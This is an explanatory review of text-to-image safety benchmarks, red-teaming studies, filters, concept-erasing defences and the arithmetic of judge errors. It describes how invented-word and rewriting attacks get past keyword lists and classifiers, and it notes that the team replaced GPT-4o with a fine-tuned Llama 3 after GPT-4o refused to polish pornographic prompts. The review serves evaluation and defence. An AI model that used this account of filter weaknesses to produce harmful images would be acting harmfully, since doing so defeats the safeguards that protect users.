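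Zhang and colleagues wanted prompts that state their harmful content clearly and reliably produce it. They worked in six stages:

1. *Collection.* They took prompts about pornography, violence and disturbing content from I2P and two video benchmarks. For copyright, GPT-4o wrote prompts from pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies. For illegal activities, it combined visual details associated with each crime. This produced 12,251 prompts.
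2. *Polishing.* GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to be specific and to emphasise its category. It refused to polish the pornographic ones, so the team trained a Llama 3 model on the other rewrites and used that instead.
3. *Removing duplicates.* They discarded prompts that were too similar to others, as measured by CLIP.
4. *Assigning categories.* GPT-4o proposed labels and people checked them.
5. *Checking that the prompts work.* The team generated four images from each prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX. People removed prompts whose images didn't show the intended content.
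6. *Recording reasons.* People noted which visible details made the images risky.

The finished set has 6,432 prompts. To compare it with earlier sets, Zhang and colleagues measured prompt effectiveness, the share of generated images that a detector flags. They used only the kinds of harm that the sets share and generated one image per prompt with each of eight generators. They checked images from pornographic prompts with LAION's detector and all other images with Q16. T2I-RiskyPrompt averaged 0.741, compared with 0.320 for I2P and 0.512 for T2ISafety.

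The fifth stage gives T2I-RiskyPrompt an advantage on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Its average without those two generators is still 0.730, so the prompts also work well on generators that were not used to select them.

Zhang and colleagues also consider their prompts clearer because they have much lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. T2I-RiskyPrompt's average is 86, while I2P and T2ISafety both average around 2,600. The difference is partly because language models rewrote T2I-RiskyPrompt's prompts. Real users' prompts are often less tidy, so the benchmark may not predict what happens in ordinary use.

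### Risk ratios for eight generators

For the main results, the team generated two images from each prompt. The risk ratio is the share of prompts for which the judge flagged at least one image. The judge was the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The team gave it each image with the annotators' notes on what made that prompt's pictures risky, and it output only whether the image contained any of those things.

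With these notes, this judge recognised 91.8% of risky images, up from 71.0%, but the test had no harmless images, so its false positive rate is unknown. Any false positives would raise the risk ratio, and the judge has two chances to produce one for each prompt because each prompt has two images.

The table lists the generators from weakest to strongest. Zhang and colleagues took this order from the report on HiDream, the last generator in the table.

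| Generator | Explicit pornography | Drug crimes | Logos | Average of 14 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.976 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| PixArt-α | 0.208 | 0.829 | 0.529 | 0.774 |
| SDXL | 0.707 | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| FLUX | 0.955 | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.889 |
| CogView4 | 0.760 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.881 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.834 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.923 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
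| HiDream | 0.781 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.903 |

PixArt-α's low figure for pornography suggests that its developers suppressed nudity but paid less attention to other harms. T2ISafety's detailed figures also support this, with PixArt-α safe on 95.7% of the sexual prompts but only 15.1% of the disturbing ones. The two benchmarks' results agree much less on overall safety. Of the four generators tested in both, T2ISafety ranks SDXL safest on toxicity, followed by Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt-α, while T2I-RiskyPrompt ranks PixArt-α safest and Stable Diffusion 3 least safe.

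### Concept erasing and other defences

Both teams also tested ways of making an older generator safer. Li and colleagues applied four methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. UCE edits the layers that connect words to the image, and ESD and MACE retrain parts of the model. The fourth, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), is strictly a form of safety guidance. At each step, it replaces the generator's usual noise estimate with

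*e* + *s* · (*p* − *e* − *g*)

where *e* is the estimate without a prompt, *p* is the estimate with the user's prompt, and *s* is the strength of the guidance. The correction *g* points towards a list of unsafe terms, such as "violence", "nudity" and "drug use", so subtracting it moves the image away from them. Schramowski and colleagues set *g* to zero wherever the prompt isn't already pulling the image towards those terms, to avoid disturbing the rest of the picture.

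These are the safety rates on T2ISafety's toxicity prompts:

| Method | Sexual | Violence | Illegal activity | Disturbing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.391 | 0.428 | 0.786 | 0.479 | 0.527 |
| ESD | 0.727 | 0.458 | 0.800 | 0.578 | 0.642 |
| SLD | 0.819 | 0.559 | 0.813 | 0.635 | 0.687 |
| UCE | 0.771 | 0.673 | 0.820 | 0.659 | 0.711 |
| MACE | 0.899 | 0.761 | 0.823 | 0.682 | 0.799 |

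MACE cut the share of unsafe outputs from 47% to 20%. All four methods worked best on sexual content and had little effect on the illegal activity category, which was already the safest.

MACE's safety rate doesn't show whether its pictures are still good, because a generator that no longer follows prompts properly will also produce fewer harmful images. Zhang and colleagues checked for this when they tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE again did well on safety, lowering the risk ratio from 0.976 to 0.190 for explicit pornography and from 0.852 to 0.096 for terrifying content. But on harmless prompts its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt, fell from 30.97 to 25.08, the largest drop of the nine. MACE's high safety rate on T2ISafety may therefore come partly from damage to the generator.

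A newer method, TRCE, kept the CLIP score at 30.48 and was the most effective against pornography, but no method was best for everything. SPEED, which edits the model's weights, reduced the risk ratio for political figures from 0.914 to 0.201 with no loss in CLIP score. It did not reduce the ratio for cartoon characters, which was 0.854 compared with 0.826 for the unprotected generator. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how varied copyrighted characters look, though TRCE did reduce that ratio to 0.157. Because results vary this much, an operator would need to test a defence separately on each kind of content it is supposed to remove.

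### Why SDXL's two scores are so far apart

Zhang and colleagues ran SDXL on T2ISafety's prompts as well as their own. Their comparison of the prompt sets helps explain how the same generator can produce unsafe images for 17% of one benchmark's prompts and 82% of another's. The "shared harms" in the table are pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities.

| Prompts given to SDXL | Judge | How the figure counts | Unsafe |
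|---|---|---|---|
| T2ISafety, all toxicity | ImageGuard | Share of outputs | 17.4% |
| T2ISafety, shared harms | LAION's detector and Q16 | One image per prompt | 33.6% |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, shared harms | LAION's detector and Q16 | One image per prompt | 60.8% |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, shared harms | Qwen2.5-VL with notes | Either of two images | 79.1% |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, all harms | Qwen2.5-VL with notes | Either of two images | 82.0% |

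The first step roughly doubles the figure without changing the benchmark. Leaving out hate and humiliation explains little of the increase, since T2ISafety's detailed results imply about 19.5% for the remaining harms. The change of judge probably matters more, because Q16 tends to flag harmless pictures of dangerous objects and ImageGuard may miss some harmful pictures. Zhang and colleagues also used only 424 of T2ISafety's prompts. They ran SDXL at 512 × 512 pixels, half its intended width and height, which could have changed the pictures.

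The second step, from 33.6% to 60.8%, is the largest. The generator, the detectors and the number of images stay the same, and only the prompts differ. Zhang and colleagues had polished their prompts and kept only those that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, so a high figure is unsurprising.

Counting a prompt as unsafe if either of its two images is unsafe raises the figure considerably. If each image had an independent 60.8% chance of being unsafe, at least one of the two would be unsafe 84.6% of the time. Images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the increase is smaller than that. Changing the judge could have raised or lowered the figure. Adding copyright and political content raises the average by only three points.

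T2ISafety's 17% is a better guide to how SDXL responds to the varied, often vague prompts that people post online, and T2I-RiskyPrompt's 82% to how it responds to clear requests from someone who wants the harmful picture. Neither figure is an estimate of how often SDXL's users receive harmful pictures.

### Are more capable generators riskier?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that stronger generators are riskier because they follow instructions better and can draw details such as drug equipment or legible logos. On their main results, the rank correlation between capability and the average risk ratio is 0.81, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

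Part of this comes from how the team chose the prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average, but it was also one of the two generators used to select the prompts. The team used the same two random seeds for the selection and the final test, so its score largely repeats the selection result. The pattern remains without Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, with a correlation of 0.94 among the other six generators. But the selection may still favour newer generators in general, since it discarded any prompt that worked on an old generator and failed on both newer ones.

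The effectiveness comparison allows a better check because it uses the same eight generators and the same detectors with different prompts. The correlation between capability and the share of flagged images is 0.79 for T2I-RiskyPrompt, 0.26 for T2ISafety and −0.33 for I2P. With only eight generators, small differences between correlations mean little, but the gap between T2I-RiskyPrompt and I2P is large. Better generators seem to produce more harmful images when the prompt clearly describes the harm, but they may produce fewer on vague or mostly harmless prompts because they stay closer to what the user wrote.

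*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that generate images, including Janus-Pro and VILA-U. Given long descriptions of unsafe pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced unsafe images 28% of the time on average, compared with 61% for Janus-Pro. With the same prompts translated into Chinese, neither version of Stable Diffusion produced any unsafe images, because they could not interpret the prompts, while about 20% of Janus-Pro's images were still unsafe.

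To test whether poor understanding also explained the English results, the team took 50 unsafe prompts from the message board 4chan and wrote harmless versions of them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled or text-filled pictures 80% of the time for the unsafe prompts and 75.5% for the harmless ones, so a safety mechanism wasn't the main cause. The judge labelled almost all the damaged pictures from the unsafe prompts as safe, which made the generator look safer. These failure rates are surprisingly high for requests as simple as a man hugging someone's girlfriend, and the test is worth repeating because the team's settings may have been partly responsible.

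In a newer study of commercial generators, Zhu and colleagues found that Google's original Nano Banana and its later Nano Banana Pro refused almost the same share of the study's harmful requests, 2.7% and 2.5%. But the share of pictures that scored above 4 out of 5 for realising the harm rose from 25% with the original to 86% with Pro, and the average score for following the prompt rose from 4.01 to 4.62.

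Zhu and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation between how harmful a picture was and how closely it followed the prompt. This correlation is less informative than it looks because every prompt asked for something harmful, so a picture that followed its prompt closely would nearly always score high for harm. The same three models also assigned both scores. The results are still useful for judging how little refusals helped. After allowing for refusals, about 90% of requests to GPT Image 2 produced a picture scoring above 4 for harm, compared with about 17% for Wan 2.7 Image, which refused less often.

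### Older prompts on the generators of 2026

Most of the generators in the T2ISafety and T2I-RiskyPrompt papers date from 2022 to early 2025. *InGuard* reports results for five newer open-weight generators on the pornographic prompts from several benchmarks. The Alibaba team made its own set, RevGen, by having a vision-language model describe real images in enough detail for a generator to recreate them. The figures are the share of images that another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, flagged.

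| Generator | I2P | T2ISafety | RevGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 16.5% | 16.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 4.3% | 12.8% | 51.7% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 12.8% | 19.2% | 76.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 3.2% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| InternVL-U | 4.3% | 8.9% | 47.1% |

These generators look much safer on the T2ISafety prompts than Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose pictures ImageGuard judged unsafe for more than 60% of the sexual prompts. The judges differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Developers may have removed more explicit pictures from the training data, or the newer generators may respond less to the keywords in older prompts. RevGen's results show that all five can still draw pornography when a prompt describes it fully. A developer who tested FLUX.2-klein only with I2P could report that it was about 97% safe on pornographic prompts, even though nearly a third of its pictures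 from RevGen's prompts were pornographic.

RevGen's developers built it partly to show the need for their own guardrail, so an independent test would be welcome. But they did not select prompts by whether these generators failed on them, as the T2I-RiskyPrompt team did with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

Wording also affects whether commercial generators refuse a request. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested requests for superheroes, cartoon and video game characters, logos and celebrities. Some prompts named the subject, while others only described it or listed keywords. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 0% of requests for one combination of subject and wording and 40% for another. Refusal rates for Google's Nano Banana ranged from 3% to at least 39%. A single refusal rate for either generator would therefore depend heavily on the mix of prompts.

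## Stress tests with adversarial prompts

A generator may refuse a request in one wording but fulfil it in another, so a test that uses only one wording can miss the weakness. Researchers therefore also test safeguards with adversarial prompts. This is usually called red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail in order to measure and repair the failures.

### How a stress test works

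Published tests differ in detail, but a complete one has six steps:

1. *Fix the policy and the system.* The testers write down what counts as harmful, then choose a generator, its filters and their thresholds.
2. *Run plain harmful prompts.* These cover every category of harm, and their results are the baseline.
3. *Produce variants.* People or software alter the plain prompts.
4. *Run every variant through every filter.* The testers record the result for each filter alone and for all of them together.
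5. *Judge the images.* A person, or a model that isn't one of the filters, decides which images are harmful.
6. *Report the results by filter and by category.* An average can hide a filter that stops nudity and lets through gore.

*JailbreakDiffBench* defines a successful attack strictly. The altered prompt must pass the prompt filter, the generator must produce prohibited content, and the image must pass the image filter. The judge must then label the image harmful, and the image must match the original request. The last condition excludes cases where altering the prompt changed the subject of the image. However, Jin and colleagues leave this condition out of their formula for the attack success rate and report the match separately.

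The results also depend on what the tester can see:

| Access | What the tester can use | Whose position this resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The internal numbers of the text encoder or a filter | Someone who has downloaded an open model |
| Filter verdicts | A notice that the system has blocked a request | A customer who receives a refusal message |
| Outputs only | A picture or no picture, without a reason | A customer of a service that doesn't explain its refusals |

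A test is "white-box" if the tester has access to the weights and "black-box" otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack test as black-box, meaning that the tester knows nothing about the generator or its filters and gets either an image or a notice that the system has blocked the request. But one of their five methods uses the weights of a text encoder, and Jin and colleagues classify that method as white-box. This makes little difference for Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download its text encoder. Against a commercial generator with a private encoder, the method would need a substitute encoder and might do worse.

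Most of the automated methods in these tests either search for invented words that mean nothing to a reader but still produce the forbidden subject, or use a language model to rewrite the request in readable but indirect language. People who write adversarial prompts by hand are less systematic, and often find a harmful image by chance, without using any particular trick.

### Plain prompts against each filter

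Zhang and colleagues first gave the unaltered T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters. Two filters, a keyword list and a text classifier, check the prompt. The other two check the image. LAION's detector detects sexual content, and Q16 covers most other harms. The table gives risk ratios, where lower is better.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Other disturbing content | Published average of 14 subcategories |
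|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.676 | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.790 |
| LAION's detector | 0.172 | 0.670 | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.662 |
| Q16 | 0.834 | 0.180 | 0.720 | 0.369 | 0.510 |
| Text classifier | 0.013 | 0.261 | 0.627 | 0.393 | 0.170 |
| Keywords | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.294 | 0.119 |
| All four | 0.000 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.262 | 0.089 |

LAION's detector stopped most of the explicit pornography and most of the sexually suggestive images (cutting the risk ratio for the latter from 0.923 to 0.109), but almost nothing else. Q16 did roughly the opposite, so an operator who used only one of them would miss many unsafe images.

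The text classifier's published average of 0.170 seems to be a mistake. Its 14 subcategory figures average 0.247, and 0.170 is also its figure for political metaphors, so someone may have copied the wrong cell. Correcting the average doesn't change the ranking of the filters, but it means the text classifier let through about 45% more than the published figure implies.

The keyword list did better than any other single filter because Zhang and colleagues built it from the same benchmark prompts they tested it on. They asked GPT-4o to extract keywords from the prompts and kept the most frequent 20 or so for most subcategories. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they included every name that appeared, which produced 440 entries for logos alone. An operator can't build a list from requests that users haven't written yet. Jin and colleagues tested a general word list on prompts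 from other sources, and it caught only 16% of the harmful ones.

The test also had no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored a perfect 0. The keyword list contains ordinary words such as "dark", "store" and "power". An operator who applied the whole list to every request would block a picture of a dark forest or a village store.

From these results, Zhang and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts are generally easier to identify than harmful images. That may be true of their benchmark, since they polished its prompts to emphasise the harm. But they compared a custom keyword list with two older image classifiers that don't cover logos or cartoon characters. The small vision-language model they used as a judge recognised 71% of risky images when given only the category definitions, so a newer image filter would probably have narrowed the gap.

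### Altered prompts against the same filters

For the attack test, Zhang and colleagues took 50 prompts from each of the 14 subcategories, 700 in total, and altered them with five methods. Two use invented words, and three use a language model to rewrite the prompt. The table shows the average risk ratio for the unaltered prompts and for the most successful method in each group.

| Filter | Unaltered | Invented words | Rewriting |
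|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| LAION's detector | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Q16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The keyword list, which can only match words that are on it, went from the best single filter to one of the weakest. The text classifier's risk ratio rose only from 0.19 to 0.23 against the method that had evaded the list. That method keeps the prompt's embedding close to the original, and Zhang and colleagues describe the classifier as working on embeddings, so it can still recognise the meaning.

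They conclude that keyword lists are vulnerable to invented words and that classifiers based on embeddings are vulnerable to rewriting. The strongest methods fit this pattern, but the others don't. The second invented-word method scored 0.17 against the keyword list, a lower score than two of the three rewriting methods. Against the text classifier it scored 0.40, higher than two of the rewriting methods. A developer who tested one method from each family could therefore misjudge a filter's weaknesses.

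The image filters had the highest risk ratios, so Zhang and colleagues also describe them as more susceptible to attack. But these filters had already let through many of the images from unaltered prompts, and the attacks raised their risk ratios by no more than 0.12, compared with 0.62 for the keyword list. LAION's detector and Q16 did badly mainly because each covers only some harms.

Using all four filters together made the attacks much less successful. Four of the five methods had success rates of 0.09 or lower, and the strongest rewriting method reached 0.25. That method's success rate varied widely by category: 0.60 for sexually suggestive images, 0.48 for explicit pornography, 0.12 for weapons and conflicts, and 0.06 for bloody content. The combined filters had stopped every plain pornographic prompt, so a developer who tested only plain prompts would have thought explicit pornography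 was their strongest category.

The 700 prompts seem to have been easier to filter than the rest of the benchmark. In the full test, 22% of the prompts about weapons and conflicts got past the keyword list and produced a harmful image, but none of the 50 such prompts in the sample did. The chance of this in a random sample is a few in a million. The attack results are therefore best compared with the unaltered prompts in the same sample, not with the full test.

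Some category headings in the published attack results also appear to be in the wrong order. In the full test, the text classifier's risk ratio was 0.627 for logos and 0.090 for theft. The attack results list 0.16 for logos and 0.66 for theft, again without any alteration. The two sets agree much better if the columns follow the order in another of the paper's figures. This doesn't affect the averages or the categories mentioned here, but anyone using the results for drugs, theft, logos or cartoon characters should check them against the original data.

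### JailbreakDiffBench's prompts and filters

Jin and colleagues used a more realistic prompt filter than a keyword list. Before using older prompts from I2P, they had each of its 4,703 prompts relabeled by five annotators and took the majority vote. If there was no clear majority, the five discussed the prompt until they agreed.

The annotators judged 36% of the I2P prompts safe or irrelevant to the safety of image generators. Another 35% raised only a copyright problem, a category that I2P doesn't have. The remaining 29% covered all other harms, including disinformation. Many studies, including SafeGuider, count every I2P prompt as harmful, so a filter's score can drop when it allows a harmless request. The new labels are also open to dispute, because their definition of disinformation includes any reference to a political figure or famous person.

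The benchmark's final prompt set combines 3,750 harmful prompts from several sources with 10,000 harmless ones and 2,000 adversarial ones. The general models did best at catching harmful prompts, but GPT-4o, which caught 91% of the harmful and adversarial prompts, also wrongly flagged 55% of the harmless ones. After Jin and colleagues added examples to its instructions, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 29%. With examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini did better overall, catching 77% and wrongly flagging 7%.

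Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the prompts, harmful or harmless. Its ROC AUC was 0.66, so its scores contained some information about which prompts were harmful. The set included many openly sexual prompts, and Llama Guard has a category for those, so the zero result could well be due to an error in running the model or reading its answers. It doesn't show how well Llama Guard would screen image prompts.

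All 2,000 adversarial prompts came from one method that uses invented words. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of the prompts in their original form and 87.9% after the method's developers removed the non-dictionary words. Strings that get past a keyword list may therefore make a prompt easier for a language model to detect.

To test image filters, the team produced images with ten generators and had people label them. The final set had 5,439 harmful images and 6,000 harmless ones.

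| Image filter | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multi-headed classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o had an advantage, because its instructions listed nearly the same harms as the annotators' guidelines. The others used their own definitions of harm, so some of their misses may be images that those definitions allow. This probably doesn't fully explain the result for OpenAI's moderation service, which had a ROC AUC of 0.50 here, no better than guessing, but 0.92 for sexual images in the tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues.

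A strong image filter can still miss nudity if the rest of the scene changes. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 unsafe images to study harmless changes of context. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

### Passing the filters without producing harm

Jin and colleagues tested attacks using 400 plain prompts, 50 from each of eight categories. They left out copyright because people found it hard to verify. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, the multi-headed classifier filtered the images, and GPT-4o judged the results. They published results for five attack methods on seven generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.

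The two rewriting methods got past both filters 50% to 58.5% of the time, but only 1.75% to 8.25% of their prompts produced an image that the judge labelled harmful. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, 228 of the 400 prompts from one method passed both filters, but only 33 of those produced a harmful image. In the other cases, the rewriting had presumably removed the harm along with the suspicious wording. The bypass rate alone would therefore overstate this system's vulnerability by a factor of about seven.

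The other three methods passed the filters far less often, at most 8.25% of the time. On all seven generators, the judge found that every image they got through was harmful. This is surprising, and it could mean that these methods, or the software that ran them, recorded a bypass only when the image was harmful.

These success rates are much lower than the best ones against individual filters in Zhang and colleagues' test. The same invented-word method succeeded 64% of the time against their keyword list but no more than 5.25% of the time here. The most likely reason is that a language model had replaced the keyword list. Zhang and colleagues also generated two images per prompt and counted a success if either one qualified, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

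Jin and colleagues' main results don't include the unaltered prompts, so it is unclear whether the attacks worked any better than those prompts. In the team's own filter tests, GPT-4o-mini missed about 17% of the plain harmful prompts in the eight categories, and the multi-headed classifier missed about 46% of the harmful images. If these misses were independent and every prompt produced a harmful image, nearly 8% of the unaltered prompts would have succeeded. The true figure could be lower, because some prompts don't produce the requested image. But the best attacks succeeded only 8.25% of the time, so they may have been little better than the unaltered prompts.

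The results also don't clearly support the paper's suggestion that older generators are more vulnerable than newer ones. One rewriting method succeeded more often on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (8.25%) than on FLUX (4.75%), but an invented-word method succeeded slightly more often on FLUX (8.25%) than on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (7%). With 400 prompts, the second difference is only five images.

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) also compared attacks and found that the most effective ones succeeded over 60% of the time on most of the generators tested. This doesn't contradict the figure of about 8%, because RT2I-Bench measures something broader. It also includes attacks meant to make a generator draw something that doesn't match the request, such as a lamp instead of a cat, which makes the product worse but doesn't harm anyone.

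Glentis and colleagues also kept the prompts that worked on a wide range of generators so that other researchers can reuse them. Of these, 1,439 produce mismatched or attacker-chosen images, and only 173 produce toxic images. Those 173 are useful for checking whether a new safeguard stops known attacks. But like SALAD-Bench's attack-enhanced set, they were chosen because they had already worked, so a generator's failure rate on them would overstate how often attacks work in general.

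### People as testers

Automated methods usually start from a harmful request and disguise it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) instead asked the public to find prompts that look safe but produce harmful images. Such prompts matter even without an attacker, because an ordinary user could type one by accident.

In this online competition, a participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from several generators, in random order and without the generators' names. If an image was harmful, the participant could submit it and answer four questions about the prompt's strategy, the wording that would describe the image accurately, the kind of harm it showed, and the group it targeted, if any.

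Five professional raters then checked each submission. Participants earned points when the raters judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and more if their prompts were varied. Without the bonus for variety, a participant could have done well by submitting slightly changed versions of one successful prompt.

In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. More than a third of these pairs came from one person. The organisers estimate from website traffic that over half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa. An open competition can therefore miss many of the people whose views its organisers want.

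Participants reported no deliberate strategy for half of the submissions. The organisers found some patterns in the explanations for the rest. Generators often ignored words such as "not" and drew what the prompt had excluded. They also filled in vague prompts with stereotypes, and missed religious or cultural meanings that would be obvious to some users.

The raters disagreed with the participants most about stereotypes. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 images, but at least three of an image's five raters agreed in only 3 cases. For sexual images, the numbers were 821 and 769. The organisers suggest that people's backgrounds influence what they recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A benchmark that kept only labels with majority support would have discarded nearly all of the stereotype reports, possibly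 including some from members of the groups pictured.

### Where people and classifiers disagreed

Quaye and colleagues also ran the submissions through proprietary classifiers, five for text and seven for images. A prompt or image counted as unsafe if at least one classifier flagged it. The table shows the share of submissions with each combination of prompt and image verdicts.

| Raters' verdict | Classifiers: safe | Classifiers: unsafe |
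|---|---|---|
| Prompt safe | 43.9% | 8.6% |
| Prompt unsafe | 32.8% | 14.8% |
| Image safe | 25.7% | 3.7% |
| Image unsafe | 9.9% | 60.6% |

The text classifiers missed more than two thirds of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe, while the image classifiers missed about one in seven of the unsafe images. The text classifiers performed worst on coded language, harmless objects that resemble something harmful, and prompts that target people's sexual orientation.

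The raters' verdicts on prompts also predicted unsafe images better than the classifiers' did. The image was unsafe 87% of the time when only the raters considered the prompt unsafe, and 37% of the time when only the classifiers did. This comparison may overstate how well the raters predicted unsafe images, because they judged the prompt and the image in the same task. Someone who has just seen a bloody picture may read blood into the prompt. The organisers also counted a prompt as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe, so an "unsure" had the same effect as an "unsafe".

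Both the raters and the classifiers considered 657 of the prompts safe, yet the raters judged 64% of the resulting images unsafe. Better prompt filters alone would catch few of these cases, since even the raters saw nothing wrong with the wording. An image filter has a better chance, but some images would still reach the user, like the 9.9% that the image classifiers missed. These percentages don't estimate how often harmless-looking prompts produce harmful images in everyday use, because participants submitted only images they considered harmful.

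By 2025 the competition had collected 6,105 prompts over four rounds. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 of them, split equally among bias, hate, sexual content and violence. Four language models used these prompts, along with strategies drawn from the participants' explanations, to generate about 27,650 new ones in roughly 12 hours of computing. The number of different places mentioned in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, although some increase was likely with about 28 times as many prompts. The team withheld the new prompts to limit misuse.

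They then ran the new prompts on five older generators and used three classifiers as judges. The table shows the share of images that each judge flagged.

| Judge | Original prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Q16 | 18.4% | 11.7% |

The team describes the success rates of the two sets as comparable on average. But the new prompts appear less effective when measured with NudeNet and Q16, and more than twice as effective when measured with the Stable Diffusion checker. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker both look for nudity or sexual content, so one would expect them to agree at least on whether the new prompts are more or less effective.

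The comparison may also understate how effective the new prompts are, because the original images were ones that participants had picked out as harmful, while the new ones included every image the generators produced. NudeNet flagged 31% of the images from the new prompts about hate, close to the 36% it flagged from the sexual ones. Unless prompts about hate often lead to nudity, many of those flags must be false alarms, which makes NudeNet's figures a poor measure of how well either set of prompts works.

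## How scores are computed and how judge errors distort them

A benchmark run produces a verdict for each image or refusal. Researchers can compute quite different percentages from the same verdicts, and the judge's errors can distort any of them.

### Three rates and what they count

- *Safety rate* = outputs judged safe ÷ all outputs
- *Risk ratio* = prompts with at least one image judged harmful ÷ all prompts
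- *Attack success rate* = adversarial prompts that get past the safeguards and yield an image judged harmful ÷ all adversarial prompts tried

A generator's safety rate depends on whether refusals count as safe outputs. Suppose a generator receives 100 harmful prompts, refuses 40 and produces 60 images, 15 of them harmful. Its safety rate is 85% if refusals count as safe and 75% if they are excluded. Cheng and colleagues count refusals as safe in OVERT, their benchmark of over-refusal, and call the result the safe response rate.

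Papers also use "attack success rate" to mean different things. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which presents a safety guidance method, uses it for the share of images that NudeNet assigns a nudity probability above 0.6. The prompts in that test don't have to get past a separate filter.

### More images, higher risk

If each image from a prompt is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *K* images are safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance that at least one is unsafe is therefore

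1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For a generator whose images are unsafe 5% of the time, this gives:

| Images per prompt | Prompts with at least one unsafe image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 92.3% |

The risk ratio that Zhang and colleagues report uses two images per prompt, so it isn't comparable with a result from one image per prompt. Readers can't use this formula to convert between the two, because it assumes that images are independent, and images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If 5% of prompts always gave an unsafe image and the rest never did, the risk ratio would be 5% however many images the researchers generated per prompt. Real prompt sets fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

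Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in tests of chatbots. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but its own attack had 392 attempts at each question while the rival had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

They also sent unaltered harmful questions to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the questions, the judge labelled at least one answer harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had an 88% success rate on that model, with a different judge and about as many attempts. Much of that attack's apparent success may therefore have come from repetition. A fair test of an attack on an image generator would generate as many images from the unaltered prompts as from the altered ones.

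### What an imperfect judge reports

A judge flags some images correctly and others by mistake. The share it flags is the sum of the two:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Google's test of violent images gives realistic numbers for this formula. *ShieldGemma 2* reports that 32% of the test images were unsafe and that the classifier had 80.3% precision and 90.4% recall. In 1,000 such images, 320 would be unsafe and 680 safe. The classifier would catch 289 of the unsafe ones. Those 289 make up 80.3% of its flags, so it would flag 360 images in total, including 71 safe ones. Its false positive rate is therefore 71 out of 680, or 10.4%.

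LlavaGuard had a precision of 39.8% and a recall of 100% when given Google's policy. By the same calculation, it would flag 804 images, 484 of them safe, for a false positive rate of 71.2%.

Now suppose that each classifier judges a generator whose images are truly unsafe 5% of the time:

- ShieldGemma 2: 0.904 × 0.05 + 0.104 × 0.95 = 0.144
- LlavaGuard: 1.00 × 0.05 + 0.712 × 0.95 = 0.726

One benchmark would report that 14% of the images are violent and the other would report 73%, for the same generator. The distortion changes with the true rate:

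| True rate | Reported by ShieldGemma 2 | Reported by LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.4% | 71.2% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 72.6% |
| 20% | 26.4% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 85.6% |

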